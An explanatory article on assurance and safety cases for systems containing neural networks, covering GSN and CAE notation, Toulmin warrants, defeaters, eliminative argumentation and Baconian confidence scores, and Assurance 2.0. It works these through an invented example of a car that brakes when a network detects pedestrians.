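# Eliminative argumentation and defeaters: finding the machine-learning premises in a safety case

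## Safety cases for systems that contain a neural network

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. The wider term is assurance case, which also covers properties other than safety, such as security. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a trial, in which an attorney explains to the jury why the fingerprints and witness testimony bear on the defendant's guilt. In engineering, test reports take the place of the fingerprints.

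Safety cases often contain steps that nobody has written down. If part of the system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, some of those steps hold only because trained networks have so far behaved in a certain way in tests. Safety engineers can record these weak points as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. In eliminative argumentation, they build confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one.

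### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. "Unit testing is complete" is a claim, and so is "the system is safe". Evidence is a different sort of thing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe it as a pointer to some observation or experiment in the world, and a person has to judge whether the observation establishes the claim above it. The argument is the chain of claims in between: the top claim rests on subclaims, those rest on further subclaims, and at the bottom each rests on evidence. (Engineers also use "argument" for a single step in the chain, which can confuse.)

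An assumption is a claim that the author relies on and deliberately leaves without support. It applies to everything beneath the point where the author attaches it. Suppose a safety case shows that the designers have removed each hazard on their list, and assumes that the list is complete. If the assumption is false, the system may still kill someone through a hazard missing from the list, even if every claim below the assumption is true.

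The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of two common notations for drawing safety arguments. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, sets out its current form in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Circles, called solutions, refer to evidence, and parallelograms, called strategies, describe how a group of subgoals supports the goal above. Ovals marked A hold assumptions, ovals marked J hold justifications, and another shape holds context, such as the definition of a term. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". Someone who draws two subgoals under a goal is asserting that if both subgoals are true, the goal is true as well. SCSC notes that drawing an argument this way does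 not establish that it is correct.

The other notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence, or CAE, from the London firm Adelard. It has three kinds of node, one for each term in its name. A claim can include its own explanatory context, which GSN would put in a separate box. The argument node explains the approach, for example "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets an author omit this node and link a claim directly to its support if the intended audience will find the step straightforward. The strategy box in GSN is also optional, so in both notations an author can leave out the node that would state the reasoning.

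### Toulmin's warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book that strongly influenced the early development of GSN, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the link between data and a claim. In his standard example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and, when challenged, offers as data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger can accept this and still ask how it supports the claim. The answer is the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. People usually state their data and leave the warrant unspoken.

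A warrant may itself need support, which Toulmin called backing, and the kind of backing differs from field to field. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Toulmin's examples. Taxonomy backs the rule that a whale is a mammal, and statutes back the rule that a person born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. Other rules are backed only by observation. For example, people have looked at all of Jack's sisters and found that each has red hair, so any sister of Jack's may be taken to have red hair. Someone can then infer that Jack's sister Anne has red hair, but she may have dyed it since, and Verheij remarks that checking hair colour today doesn't guarantee what it will be tomorrow.

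The arrows in a safety case diagram depend on warrants, the rules that justify inferring one claim from another, but the diagram does not state them. Goodenough and colleagues take a simple case in which a system is safe because its makers have eliminated hazards A and B. They spell out the unstated rule that connects these claims as something like "if all hazards have been eliminated, a system is safe".

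There is some evidence that an analyst can reliably find such rules after the fact. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, drew 50 arguments at random from the books of a university library and easily named a suitable rule for 49 of them, though he was defending the concept of a warrant at the time and did the sorting himself. He also shows that an argument rarely has just one possible warrant, because the same step can follow from a narrow rule or a broad one. He thinks it pointless to ask which of them the author "really" assumed, and the important question is whether any of them is well established.

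Hitchcock insists that a warrant is a rule for drawing conclusions and should not be treated as a hidden premise. Safety engineers tend to ignore this distinction. Bloomfield and Rushby write the condition that makes a step valid as one more claim supporting the conclusion. This is worse philosophy by Toulmin's standards, but it is useful in practice because an engineer can attach evidence to a written claim and a reviewer can challenge it.

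### What a learned component changes

Goodenough and colleagues also supply a good example of how an argument about ordinary software can work. They take a small program with four basic blocks, stretches of code with one entrance and one exit. They define an "egregious" error as one that shows itself every time the faulty statement runs. One test passes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. Those three blocks are therefore free of egregious errors, and the tester knows exactly what is still missing: a test that runs block 3. Once every block has run successfully, no block can contain such an error, because the definition leaves no room for one. The rule behind this step needs no observations to back it. (The next step up, from the blocks to the whole program, does need a check that nobody overlooked a block.)

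Code review and test coverage cannot show that a neural network reliably finds pedestrians in camera images. Processing a single photograph typically runs nearly every line of the code, and a network that finds pedestrians badly could use the same code with different numbers. A reviewer can confirm line by line that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but whether the network finds a child behind a parked car depends on the numbers that training produced. There are often many millions of these numbers, and no specification gives the value that each should have.

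In supervised learning, the usual method for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, engineers collect example inputs x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, and assume that some unknown function f links the two. Training then adjusts a function h until it approximates f on the examples. Engineers use learning because they cannot write f down, which would mean defining a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Paterson and colleagues say that representative data sets replace detailed specifications, and that nobody can supply a complete set of possible inputs for an open environment such as a road. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million values. The car's maker needs h to generalise, meaning that it also works on images outside the training data, and the main way to find out whether it does is to test it on such images.

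The difference from conventional software is one of degree. The test of the four blocks catches only errors that appear on every run, so it can miss subtler ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that safety cases for some nuclear systems use random testing to support claims of reliability. But those cases can also use a specification and a review of the code against it, while a safety case for a network relies mostly on the tests.

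### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The example is a car that brakes by itself when a neural network detects a pedestrian ahead. An encounter is an occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car should brake, and a miss is an encounter in which the network does not detect the pedestrian in time. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are no guide to what a real car should achieve.

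- **C1:** the car fails to brake in fewer than 2 of 1,000 encounters.
- **C2:** the network misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1 of 1,000 encounters.
- **C3:** the brakes, once commanded, fail in fewer than 1 of 1,000 encounters.
- **Evidence for C2:** 3,000 test encounters without a miss.

C1 follows from C2 and C3 by addition. The car fails to brake if the network misses, or if it does not miss but the brakes then fail. If m is the rate of misses and b is the rate at which the brakes fail after a command, the total failure rate is m + (1 − m)b. This is at most m + b, which is below 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. The warrant for this step is that a car can fail to brake in only these two ways. A fault in the software that turns a detection into a braking command would be a third way that the sum leaves out.

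The step from the evidence to C2 takes more work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means, and here the two are plainly different. The evidence is a count: 3,000 encounters, no misses. What it is supposed to mean is a statement about a rate over all the encounters that the car will ever have. Statistics supplies the bridge. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a network that sits exactly on the limit, with p = 0.001, this gives

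0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497, or about 0.05.

A worse network would be even less likely to produce a clean run. So if C2 were false, a clean run of 3,000 encounters would occur at most about one time in twenty, which is why testers say the run supports C2 with 95% confidence. A clean run must include at least 2,995 encounters to reach that level, and with a single miss the test would need about 4,700.

The 95% figure means that a network at or beyond the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that C2 has a 95% probability of being true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence should distinguish a claim from its negation, and the test does this well when a network is clearly bad. A network that misses 1 in 500 would pass about once in 400 attempts. But the test also rejects some good networks, and one that misses only 1 in 10,000 would still fail about 26% of the time.

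This arithmetic is correct, but it depends on assumptions, the first of which is that the encounters are independent of one another. If the testers filmed 300 pedestrians ten times each, and the network finds a given pedestrian in either all ten recordings or none, they have only 300 independent results, not 3,000. A network with a miss rate right at C2's limit would then pass about 74% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test could support only a miss rate below roughly 1 in 100, which is ten times weaker than C2.

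The testers must also have drawn the encounters from the same distribution that the system will meet in operation. Suppose that night-time makes up a fifth of encounters on the road but only 30 of the 3,000 in the test, and that the network misses 2% of pedestrians at night and none by day. It then has about a 55% chance of completing the test without a miss (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). On the road it will miss 4 pedestrians in 1,000, four times what C2 allows. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only relative to the environment in which the system operates. A larger test with the same shortage of night-time encounters would be slow to expose the problem, and would give a more precise estimate of the miss rate for the wrong population.

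The test result also depends on labels that record where the pedestrians were, and people typically label images by hand. If the labellers and the network both miss a figure in dark clothing, the encounter is never counted. Goodenough and colleagues list a faulty "test oracle", the means of deciding whether a test has passed, among the typical doubts about any test result, so the problem is older than machine learning. With a learned component, the two errors may also share a cause. If the same people labelled the training data and missed the same kinds of figure there, the network may have learned to miss them too, and its output will match the faulty test labels.

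A final doubt is whether the network in the car is the one the testers tested. Goodenough and colleagues also list this doubt, and for ordinary software they suggest reviewing the configuration management, the record-keeping that ties each test result to a version. Evidence about an earlier version can carry little weight. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a test oracle performed well on the previous version of a system, but the requirements then changed "a little". Without further information about what changed, they give the earlier result no weight.

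Makers of learned components change them often, to add data from new cities or to fix a failure found on the road. The car may then have a different network but the same brakes, camera and 3,000 recordings on file. Which of these claims would need new support if the network were retrained or replaced?

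## Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A new network reopens some old doubts about the safety argument and leaves others settled. The team can tell which are which only if it has a record of what could be wrong with each step of the argument. Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) developed a method for keeping such a record in a series of publications between 2012 and 2015.

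### If E, then usually C, unless

Most steps in a safety case are defeasible. The premises give a good reason to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion can still be false when the premises are true, and someone who learns more may have to withdraw it. The SEI authors write such a step as

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. Each exception is a defeater. The dots are part of the form, because they stand for the exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

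For the pedestrian test, the step is roughly that if the network gets through 3,000 test encounters without a miss, it usually misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on the road, unless the testers filmed the same few people over and over, they ran the wrong version of the network, or some other exception applies. The rule about egregious errors in the four-block program, however, has no exceptions, because it is true by definition.

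Toulmin allowed for exceptions, which he called rebuttals. The philosopher John Pollock later called them defeaters and distinguished two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, drew attention to a third kind, undermining defeaters.

### Three kinds of defeater

The SEI authors explain the kinds with a version of Toulmin's example: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen.

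- A rebutting defeater is a doubt about the claim. If it is true, the claim is false. Perhaps Harry has renounced his citizenship.
- An undermining defeater is a doubt about the evidence or another premise. If it is true, the premise is false. Perhaps Harry was really born in London.
- An undercutting defeater is a doubt about the rule that leads from the premises to the claim. If it is true, the premises may be true as well, but they no longer justify the claim. Perhaps both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, in which case his birth there did not make him British.

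We can classify a doubt by supposing that it is correct and seeing what follows. If Harry renounced his citizenship, he is not British. If he was born in London, he may well be British, but not for the reason given. If his parents were foreign, he may also be British, because he could have moved to the United Kingdom and applied for citizenship later. Pollock's own example of undercutting, in *Justification and Defeat*, is an object that looks red under red lights. Because of the lights, looking red is no longer a reason to believe that the object is red. But the lights are no reason to think that it is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

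These definitions are strict, and the people who proposed them do not always follow them. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists "unless there are statically detectable coding errors" as a rebutting defeater for the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. But a program can contain a coding error that almost never causes a failure and still meet that target, so the error would not make the claim false. The scheme also causes difficulty in philosophy, where Demircioglu's *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat* examines several attempts to define undercutting and finds them all defective. Engineers can tolerate some blurring between the categories, because a doubt needs an answer whichever label it carries. The labels are useful mainly because they prompt engineers to look for doubts in three places.

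### Hazards, faults and counter-evidence

Defeaters differ from the hazards and faults that safety engineers already list, though the lists can look alike. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. A fault is a defect in the system, such as software that occasionally loses a braking command. Both exist in the world, whereas a defeater is a statement about an argument. It is a reason for doubt from the moment someone raises it until someone shows that it is wrong. "Unless the software can lose a braking command" is therefore a defeater for C1 even if the software can never lose one.

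A hazard can supply a defeater, and Goodenough gives the presence of a hazard as his example of a doubt that rebuts a claim of safety. But many defeaters involve no danger. If the testers ran the wrong version of the network, the car may still be safe, but the team lacks a reason to believe it.

Counter-evidence is an actual finding, such as a log entry that shows a miss. It can make an existing defeater more credible or suggest a new one. The team can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the counter-evidence is mistaken, or accept the finding and have less confidence. In the 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues imagine a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its makers can repair it, or they can tell users to keep it switched off below freezing and claim only that it works above freezing. For a car, such a restriction narrows the operating domain, the conditions in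 which the system is allowed to operate.

A reviewer can easily misjudge what a piece of counter-evidence contradicts. Suppose the reviewer finds one overlooked miss among the 3,000 test encounters. This contradicts the evidence, which was a run with no misses, so the test no longer supports C2 with 95% confidence. It does not contradict C2 itself, because a rate of 1 in 3,000 is well inside the limit of 1 in 1,000.

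### Eliminative induction

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the idea of building confidence by removing doubts to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 derided generalising from a list of cases that fit. Bacon wanted a scientist who studied heat to compile three tables: cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies in degree. A proposed cause survives only if it is present whenever heat is present, absent whenever heat is absent, and rises and falls with it. A single counterexample is enough to reject a proposed cause, and support for it grows with the number of different circumstances in which it has held.

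A list of favourable examples can badly mislead engineers. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) describe the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved with its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

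The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned Bacon's idea into a grading system in the 1970s. His example is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have been finding it by shape or smell, so he varied those too. Cohen's system gives each field of research a list of such relevant variables, with the one most likely to falsify a hypothesis at the top. The first test varies the first variable, the second test varies the first two, and so on. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has the grade i|n. Repeating a test may expose an earlier mistake and lower the grade, but it can't raise it.

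Cohen applied the same thinking to statistics. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but the grade depends on whether the sample represents the population in the hypothesis or only some special part of it. By this standard, 3,000 more daytime recordings would not raise the grade of the pedestrian test.

David Schum then extended the system from single hypotheses to chains of reasoning. When a witness testifies that something happened, a juror has to accept that she is reporting what she believes, that her belief is based on what her senses told her, and that her senses were accurate. Each link has its own list of doubts. A safety case is also a chain of reasoning, and the SEI authors adopted Cohen and Schum's idea, replacing Cohen's variables with defeaters.

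In their version, a successful test adds confidence only by eliminating doubts. They accept the odd consequence that if 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt, 30,000 add no further confidence. Statistically, the extra tests are still useful, but they support a different claim. In the pedestrian example, 6,000 clean encounters would support a limit of 1 miss in 2,000 at the same 95% confidence, but would add no support for C2 beyond what the first 3,000 gave.

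### Confidence maps

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein drew the method as a diagram they call a confidence map. Each box holds a claim, a piece of evidence, an inference rule or a defeater. Inference rules, which GSN arrows leave unstated, get their own boxes, so a reviewer can challenge them directly.

Their example is the keypad of a medical device, and the top-level claim is that the keypad's design does not lead users to enter wrong values. They identify three ways this could be false: a user could press two keys at once, different users could read the markings differently, or one press could register twice. Each is a rebutting defeater. The argument then uses the inference rule that the claim holds if the designers have dealt with all the design errors they identified. The undercutting defeater for this rule is that the designers may not have identified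 every error.

To remove the second possibility, the makers must show that the markings are unambiguous, but this new claim can be doubted too. Experts might review the design and find an ambiguity, or the logs might record mistakes that users made because of one. The evidence is a review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no such mistakes. But the experts may have reviewed an old design, and the logs may be inaccurate, so the evidence has undermining defeaters. The rules have undercutting defeaters: the review process may have been poor, the trials too few, or the users or conditions of use untypical. In the paper, a rebutting or undercutting defeater starts with "Unless" and an undermining one with "But".

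Each level of the argument replaces a general doubt with several specific ones. In this original form, there is always a doubt between one claim and the next. Diemert and colleagues, who include two of the SEI authors, later dropped this restriction because they found it useful to break a complex claim into simpler ones. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to keep the main argument positive and use defeaters to challenge it.

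The SEI's 2015 report *Eliminative Argumentation* named the method and gives the fullest account of it. Graydon reproduces an example from the report that resembles the pedestrian test. The claim is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, with 99% statistical confidence, and it has two independent lines of support. One is a run of 4,603 random tests without a failure, which is the number that 99% confidence requires (0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01). The defeater is "unless at least one failure is observed", which *Eliminative Argumentation* splits into a doubt about 4,100 of the tests and a doubt about the other 503. The other line of support is that the program contains no errors. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, removes the doubt about errors of the kind that such tools can find. This evidence can itself be doubted, because the tool may miss some of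 those errors or may not have been run on all the code. A separate defeater covers other kinds of error.

Each branch of a confidence map ends in a judgement about a doubt, whereas a GSN argument ends in evidence. The 2015 report marks these judgements in two ways. "OK" on an inference rule means that the rule has no undercutting defeaters because it is true by definition. "Assumed OK" means that the author sees no point in raising another doubt, though a reviewer is free to disagree. Diemert and colleagues use three markers: "OK" for evidence they accept without further doubt, "residual" for a remaining doubt they are prepared to accept, and "unavailable" for evidence that does not exist yet. The last two let a project publish its argument while some doubts are still open and show the reader where they are.

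### The pedestrian test

The same method works on the step from the 3,000 clean test encounters to C2, the claim that the network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Here are five doubts, all written with "unless" for simplicity.

- **D1:** unless the network misses 0.5% or more of pedestrians at night. This is rebutting. If a fifth of encounters happen at night, the night-time misses alone come to at least 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, and C2 is false.
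- **D2:** unless the people who labelled the recordings overlooked the same pedestrians as the network. This is undermining, because the true number of misses is then not zero.
- **D3:** unless the testers ran an earlier version of the network. This is undermining too, because the evidence is supposed to concern the network in the car.
- **D4:** unless the recordings show only 300 pedestrians, ten times each. This is undercutting. The count of 3,000 is correct, but the encounters are not independent.
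- **D5:** unless the testers filmed only in summer. Its kind depends on how the team words the evidence.

The configuration records can eliminate D3, and a list of the people in the recordings can eliminate D4. For D2, a second group could label the recordings again, but a critic may doubt those labels too, suspecting that the second group would overlook the same dark figures. Eliminating D1 requires about 600 night-time encounters without a miss (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). That is a fifth of 3,000, so a test with the right share of night-time encounters would have been just large enough.

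The list also partly answers the question about a new network. If the makers replace the network, D3 comes true at once, and the old result no longer counts as evidence about the car. D4 stays eliminated because it concerns the recordings, not the network. D2 also stays eliminated if the second group corrected the labels. The team can therefore run the same recordings through the new network, but it has to settle D1 again from the new results.

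### Test images from summer

Suppose the testers filmed encounters only between June and August, but the car will drive all year. This is clearly a problem, though people may disagree about what kind.

If the evidence is "the network missed no pedestrian in 3,000 test encounters", it is still true when all the recordings are from summer. The doubt is then undercutting, because it concerns the inference rule that leads from test encounters to all encounters on the road. If the evidence were worded more carefully, as "the network missed no pedestrian in 3,000 encounters chosen at random from a year of driving", summer-only recordings would make it false, and the same doubt would be undermining.

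Goodenough gives an example of each but doesn't remark on how similar they are. When the evidence includes the statement that the tests are a random selection from normal operation, he classifies doubts about the selection as undermining. When the argument moves directly from successful tests to a working system, he classifies "unless tests missed important conditions" as undercutting. A third wording, "unless the network misses 1% of pedestrians in winter, when a quarter of encounters happen", would give a rebutting defeater, because the overall rate would then be at least 0.0025 and C2 would be false.

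The choice of wording affects what the team does next. With the careful wording, someone checks the recording dates, finds that the evidence is false, and has to film in winter or rewrite the sentence. With the plain wording, the team may instead defend the rule by arguing that the season makes no difference to this network. They can't settle that by reading the code; they would need to know how the network, or others like it, behaves on images of people in heavy coats against snow. The worst of the three outcomes is that the team uses the careful wording and never checks the dates, because the error is then hidden in a sentence that looks like a plain report of a test.

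An author who is unsure which heading a doubt belongs under may enter it under both. This does not harm the argument, but any count of doubts will then include the same one twice.

### Counting the doubts

The SEI measures confidence in a claim by counting the defeaters that have been eliminated. If a team has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, its Baconian confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". Confidence starts at 0|n, when the team has eliminated nothing, and reaches n|n when no identified doubt is left. The SEI does not treat i|n as a fraction, so 2|4 differs from 1|2, because two doubts remain in the first case and one in the second.

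The Baconian score also differs from the probability that the claim is true. In the 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues suppose that each of the four blocks in their small program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error. The program then has a 0.996 probability of being free of such errors before anyone has tested it, and one successful test of three blocks raises this only to 0.999. The same test raises the Baconian score from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the score more informative because it reflects what the tester has learned, not what she could have assumed from the start.

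To score a higher-level claim, the team pools the doubts beneath it and counts shared ones once. For the block program, the test eliminates three of four possible errors. A proof eliminates the one doubt about the rule, but nobody has addressed the three doubts about the test result. Four of the eight doubts are therefore eliminated, which is written 4|8. In a confidence map, only the most specific doubts count. The part of the keypad map about ambiguous markings contains eight defeaters, but more specific ones replace two of them, so the denominator is six. The paper treats four of these as eliminated. The remaining two are untypical users and untypical conditions, so the score is 4|6.

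Now take the pedestrian test. The team has identified D1 to D5 and eliminated D2, D3 and D4, so it stands at 3|5. Then somebody spends an afternoon thinking harder and adds three more:

- **D6:** unless the training data included the test recordings (undercutting).
- **D7:** unless the testers counted detections that came too late to brake (undermining).
- **D8:** unless the cars on sale have a different camera from the one that filmed the test (undercutting).

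The score drops from 3|5 to 3|8, although the network, the car and the recordings have not changed since the morning. The team now understands its argument better, but its measured confidence has gone down, which would not have happened if the team had been less thorough.

The drop in confidence from 3|5 to 3|8 is partly justified. If D6 to D8 are serious, the confidence at 3|5 was too high, and an honest team should be less confident after thinking of them. But the example also shows that these scores can't be used to compare teams, because a careless team at 3|5 and a careful one at 3|8 may have run the same tests on the same car.

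### Objections to the count

No list of defeaters is ever complete, so even n|n means only that the team has eliminated every doubt it thought of. Goodenough and colleagues concede this and admit that most people find it disturbing at first. They reply that a list of hazards is never complete either, and that every safety case is open to revision when new information arrives. At some point engineers decide that they have considered enough, and the method at least lets others review that decision. This is a fair defence of listing doubts, but it gives no way to judge when the list is long enough. Diemert and colleagues say more frankly that listing doubts merely replaces the question of whether the subclaims support the claim with the question of whether anyone has overlooked a doubt. The second question needs its own argument, for example that experienced people used a systematic procedure,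 and some doubt will remain even then.

Graydon makes a different point, that doubts vary in importance. He compares two doubts about a test report. One is that the testers used the wrong version of the software, and the other is that random errors in a computer's memory corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second is extremely unlikely, but each counts as one doubt. A team that eliminates only the second therefore gets the same score, 1|2, as a team that eliminates only the first.

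The SEI researchers had noticed this too. In 2012 they said that the numbers ought to reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and promised to return to the subject. By 2013 they had decided that weights were not essential. They argued that a developer would not list trivial defeaters, just as a developer would not pad a safety case with trivial hazards to look good. That answer deals with absurd doubts like the memory error. It doesn't help much with D1 and D4, because both are serious and there is no reason to suppose they are equally so.

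Graydon's main criticism is that the count differs from what Cohen meant. Cohen's tests have a fixed order, and each includes the ones before it. If one hypothesis reaches test 3 and another reaches only test 2, the first has survived everything the second has and more, so it must have better support. The grade is a rank, so grades can't be added together. In the SEI version, the doubts have no order. A score of 3|5 can arise in ten ways, depending on which three doubts the team has eliminated, and some may give much stronger support than others. An argument with a higher score can therefore be weaker than one with a lower score. Graydon allows that the count might still be useful as a rough measure if most doubts are similar in weight, but he knew of no study that had tested this. He recommends renaming the count and warning readers that nobody has shown it to be valid.

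Easy doubts make the problem worse, because dismissing them raises the score with little effort. If the pedestrian team adds five doubts that it can dismiss in a minute each, it moves from 3|5 to 8|10. The SEI researchers assume that developers will not pad the list deliberately. Graydon answers that honest people also divide up the same uncertainty differently, and he uses an example from their work. The program in that example has four blocks and two paths, and one test covers three blocks and one path. From that test, an analyst who counts blocks gets 3|4, while an analyst who counts paths gets 1|2.

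The authors reply that one should look at the number of doubts left over, which is one in both cases. This number is a better guide than the score, since the easy doubts that took the pedestrian team from 3|5 to 8|10 leave it at two. It still depends on effort, because the afternoon's thinking raised it from two to five, and it still counts D1 and D8 equally. Its advantage is that it directs readers back to the doubts themselves, although readers who have the list have little need for the number.

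Engineers can use the method without the count. BlackBerry QNX, which used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, describes the approach as not quantitative and values it as a way to question the argument's structure as well as the evidence. Diemert and colleagues instead use four levels of confidence: unknown, low, moderate and high. In their example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests are complete, but a formal proof is not yet available. They write one inference rule that allows at most moderate confidence from inspection and testing, because these cannot prove that defects are absent, and another that allows more confidence if the proof becomes available. An engineer has to judge each level and justify it. Diemert and colleagues say that research is still needed on how to combine the levels when some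 of the supporting claims have doubts of their own.

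## How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Assurance 2.0 includes a proposed rule for when a team may stop looking for doubts, which eliminative argumentation lacks. Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, developed the method from CAE. They want the finished argument to read almost like a proof, and they use defeaters to challenge it during its development.

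### When to stop

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) require a finished case to give "indefeasible" confidence, a term from epistemology. The justification must be so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. Some doubts may remain, as long as the team has examined them and deliberately accepted them. The case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if somebody noticed one and did nothing about it.

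A team can't check indefeasibility directly, because it can't inspect doubts that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the standard is very demanding, and people have to judge whether they have met it. The SEI's n|n has the same weakness, although a team at least can't reach indefeasibility by padding a list with easy doubts.

The standard is also why Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive step, the premises only suggest the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every such step contains an "anonymous doubt", since it would be deductive if nothing were missing. The SEI form "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T" attaches the exceptions to the rule. In Assurance 2.0, the safety case's author would instead add claims that R, S and T do not apply and drop "usually". The premises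 need only be plausible, so the result is still weaker than a mathematical proof. If a gap in the reasoning can't be closed, the author has to acknowledge it.

### Five kinds of step and their side-claims

Authors may use only five kinds of step, called blocks. The pedestrian example has a use for each.

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The car brakes safely for pedestrians" becomes C1, the claim that it fails to brake in fewer than 2 of 1,000 encounters.
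- Decomposition splits a claim over a list, such as components, hazards or periods of time. A claim about all encounters could become one claim about the day and one about the night.
- Calculation derives a claim from others, as C1 follows by addition from C2 (the network's misses) and C3 (the brakes).
- Substitution replaces a claim about one property or description of the system with a claim about another. This is how an author gets from a test result to C2.
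- Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to the claim directly above it.

Most blocks also have a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step valid. For a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim is that the list contains every hazard and that the subclaims cover them in combination as well as singly. With an arrow for "implies", the step has the form

side-claim → (subclaims → parent claim),

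which is logically equivalent to

(side-claim and subclaims) → parent claim.

A side-claim therefore works like any other subclaim, but authors draw it separately so that reviewers can find the condition on which the step depends. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) let the author support a side-claim with its own argument or leave it as an explicit assumption. For early drafts, they suggest a dummy side-claim that reads "something missing here", which stays unsupported and reminds everyone that the step has a gap.

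Written out in this way, the pedestrian argument needs three more claims.

- **C4:** the network missed no pedestrian in the 3,000 test encounters.
- **C5:** the test encounters represent the encounters that the car will have in operation.
- **C6:** the car can fail to brake in only two ways, through a miss by the network or a failure of the brakes after a command.

C4 supports C2, with C5 as the side-claim. C2 and C3 support C1, with C6 as the side-claim. A full case would also need side-claims that the encounters are independent and the labels are accurate.

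### Weighing the evidence

C4 is a claim about what was measured, and C2 is the useful claim the team wants to draw from it. Bloomfield and Rushby use a wartime example to show why they keep the two separate. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because the figures came only from planes that had returned, they measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down, not which part most needed armour. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes.

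Once the useful claim stands on its own, engineers can ask how strongly the evidence supports it. The probability of the claim given the evidence is a poor guide, because it may be high only because people believed the claim beforehand, as they did with the Nimrod. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which estimate how much the evidence itself contributes. One of these comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

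Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. A result of zero means the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative result means it counts against the claim.

To apply this to the clean run of 3,000 encounters, we have to define a good and a bad network. Suppose a good network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and a bad one misses 1 in 1,000, just enough to make C2 false. The good network would complete the run without a miss with a probability of about 0.74, and the bad one with a probability of about 0.05. The ratio is about 15, and its base-10 logarithm is about 1.2. If the bad network is instead the earlier one that fails only at night, its probability of passing is about 0.55 and the measure falls to 0.13.

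The same test is therefore good evidence against one way C2 could be false but poor evidence against another. Engineers who consider only a network that fails evenly will overrate the test. They need to know how networks fail, which they can't learn from the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby don't insist on numbers, and they value the measure mainly because it makes people consider what they would have seen if the claim were false.

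### What happens to a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a team handles a doubt, which is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. A doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The person who has it adds a node to the diagram, pointing at the claim, evidence or reasoning that looks suspect. Later the team investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific claim with its own supporting argument, called a subcase.

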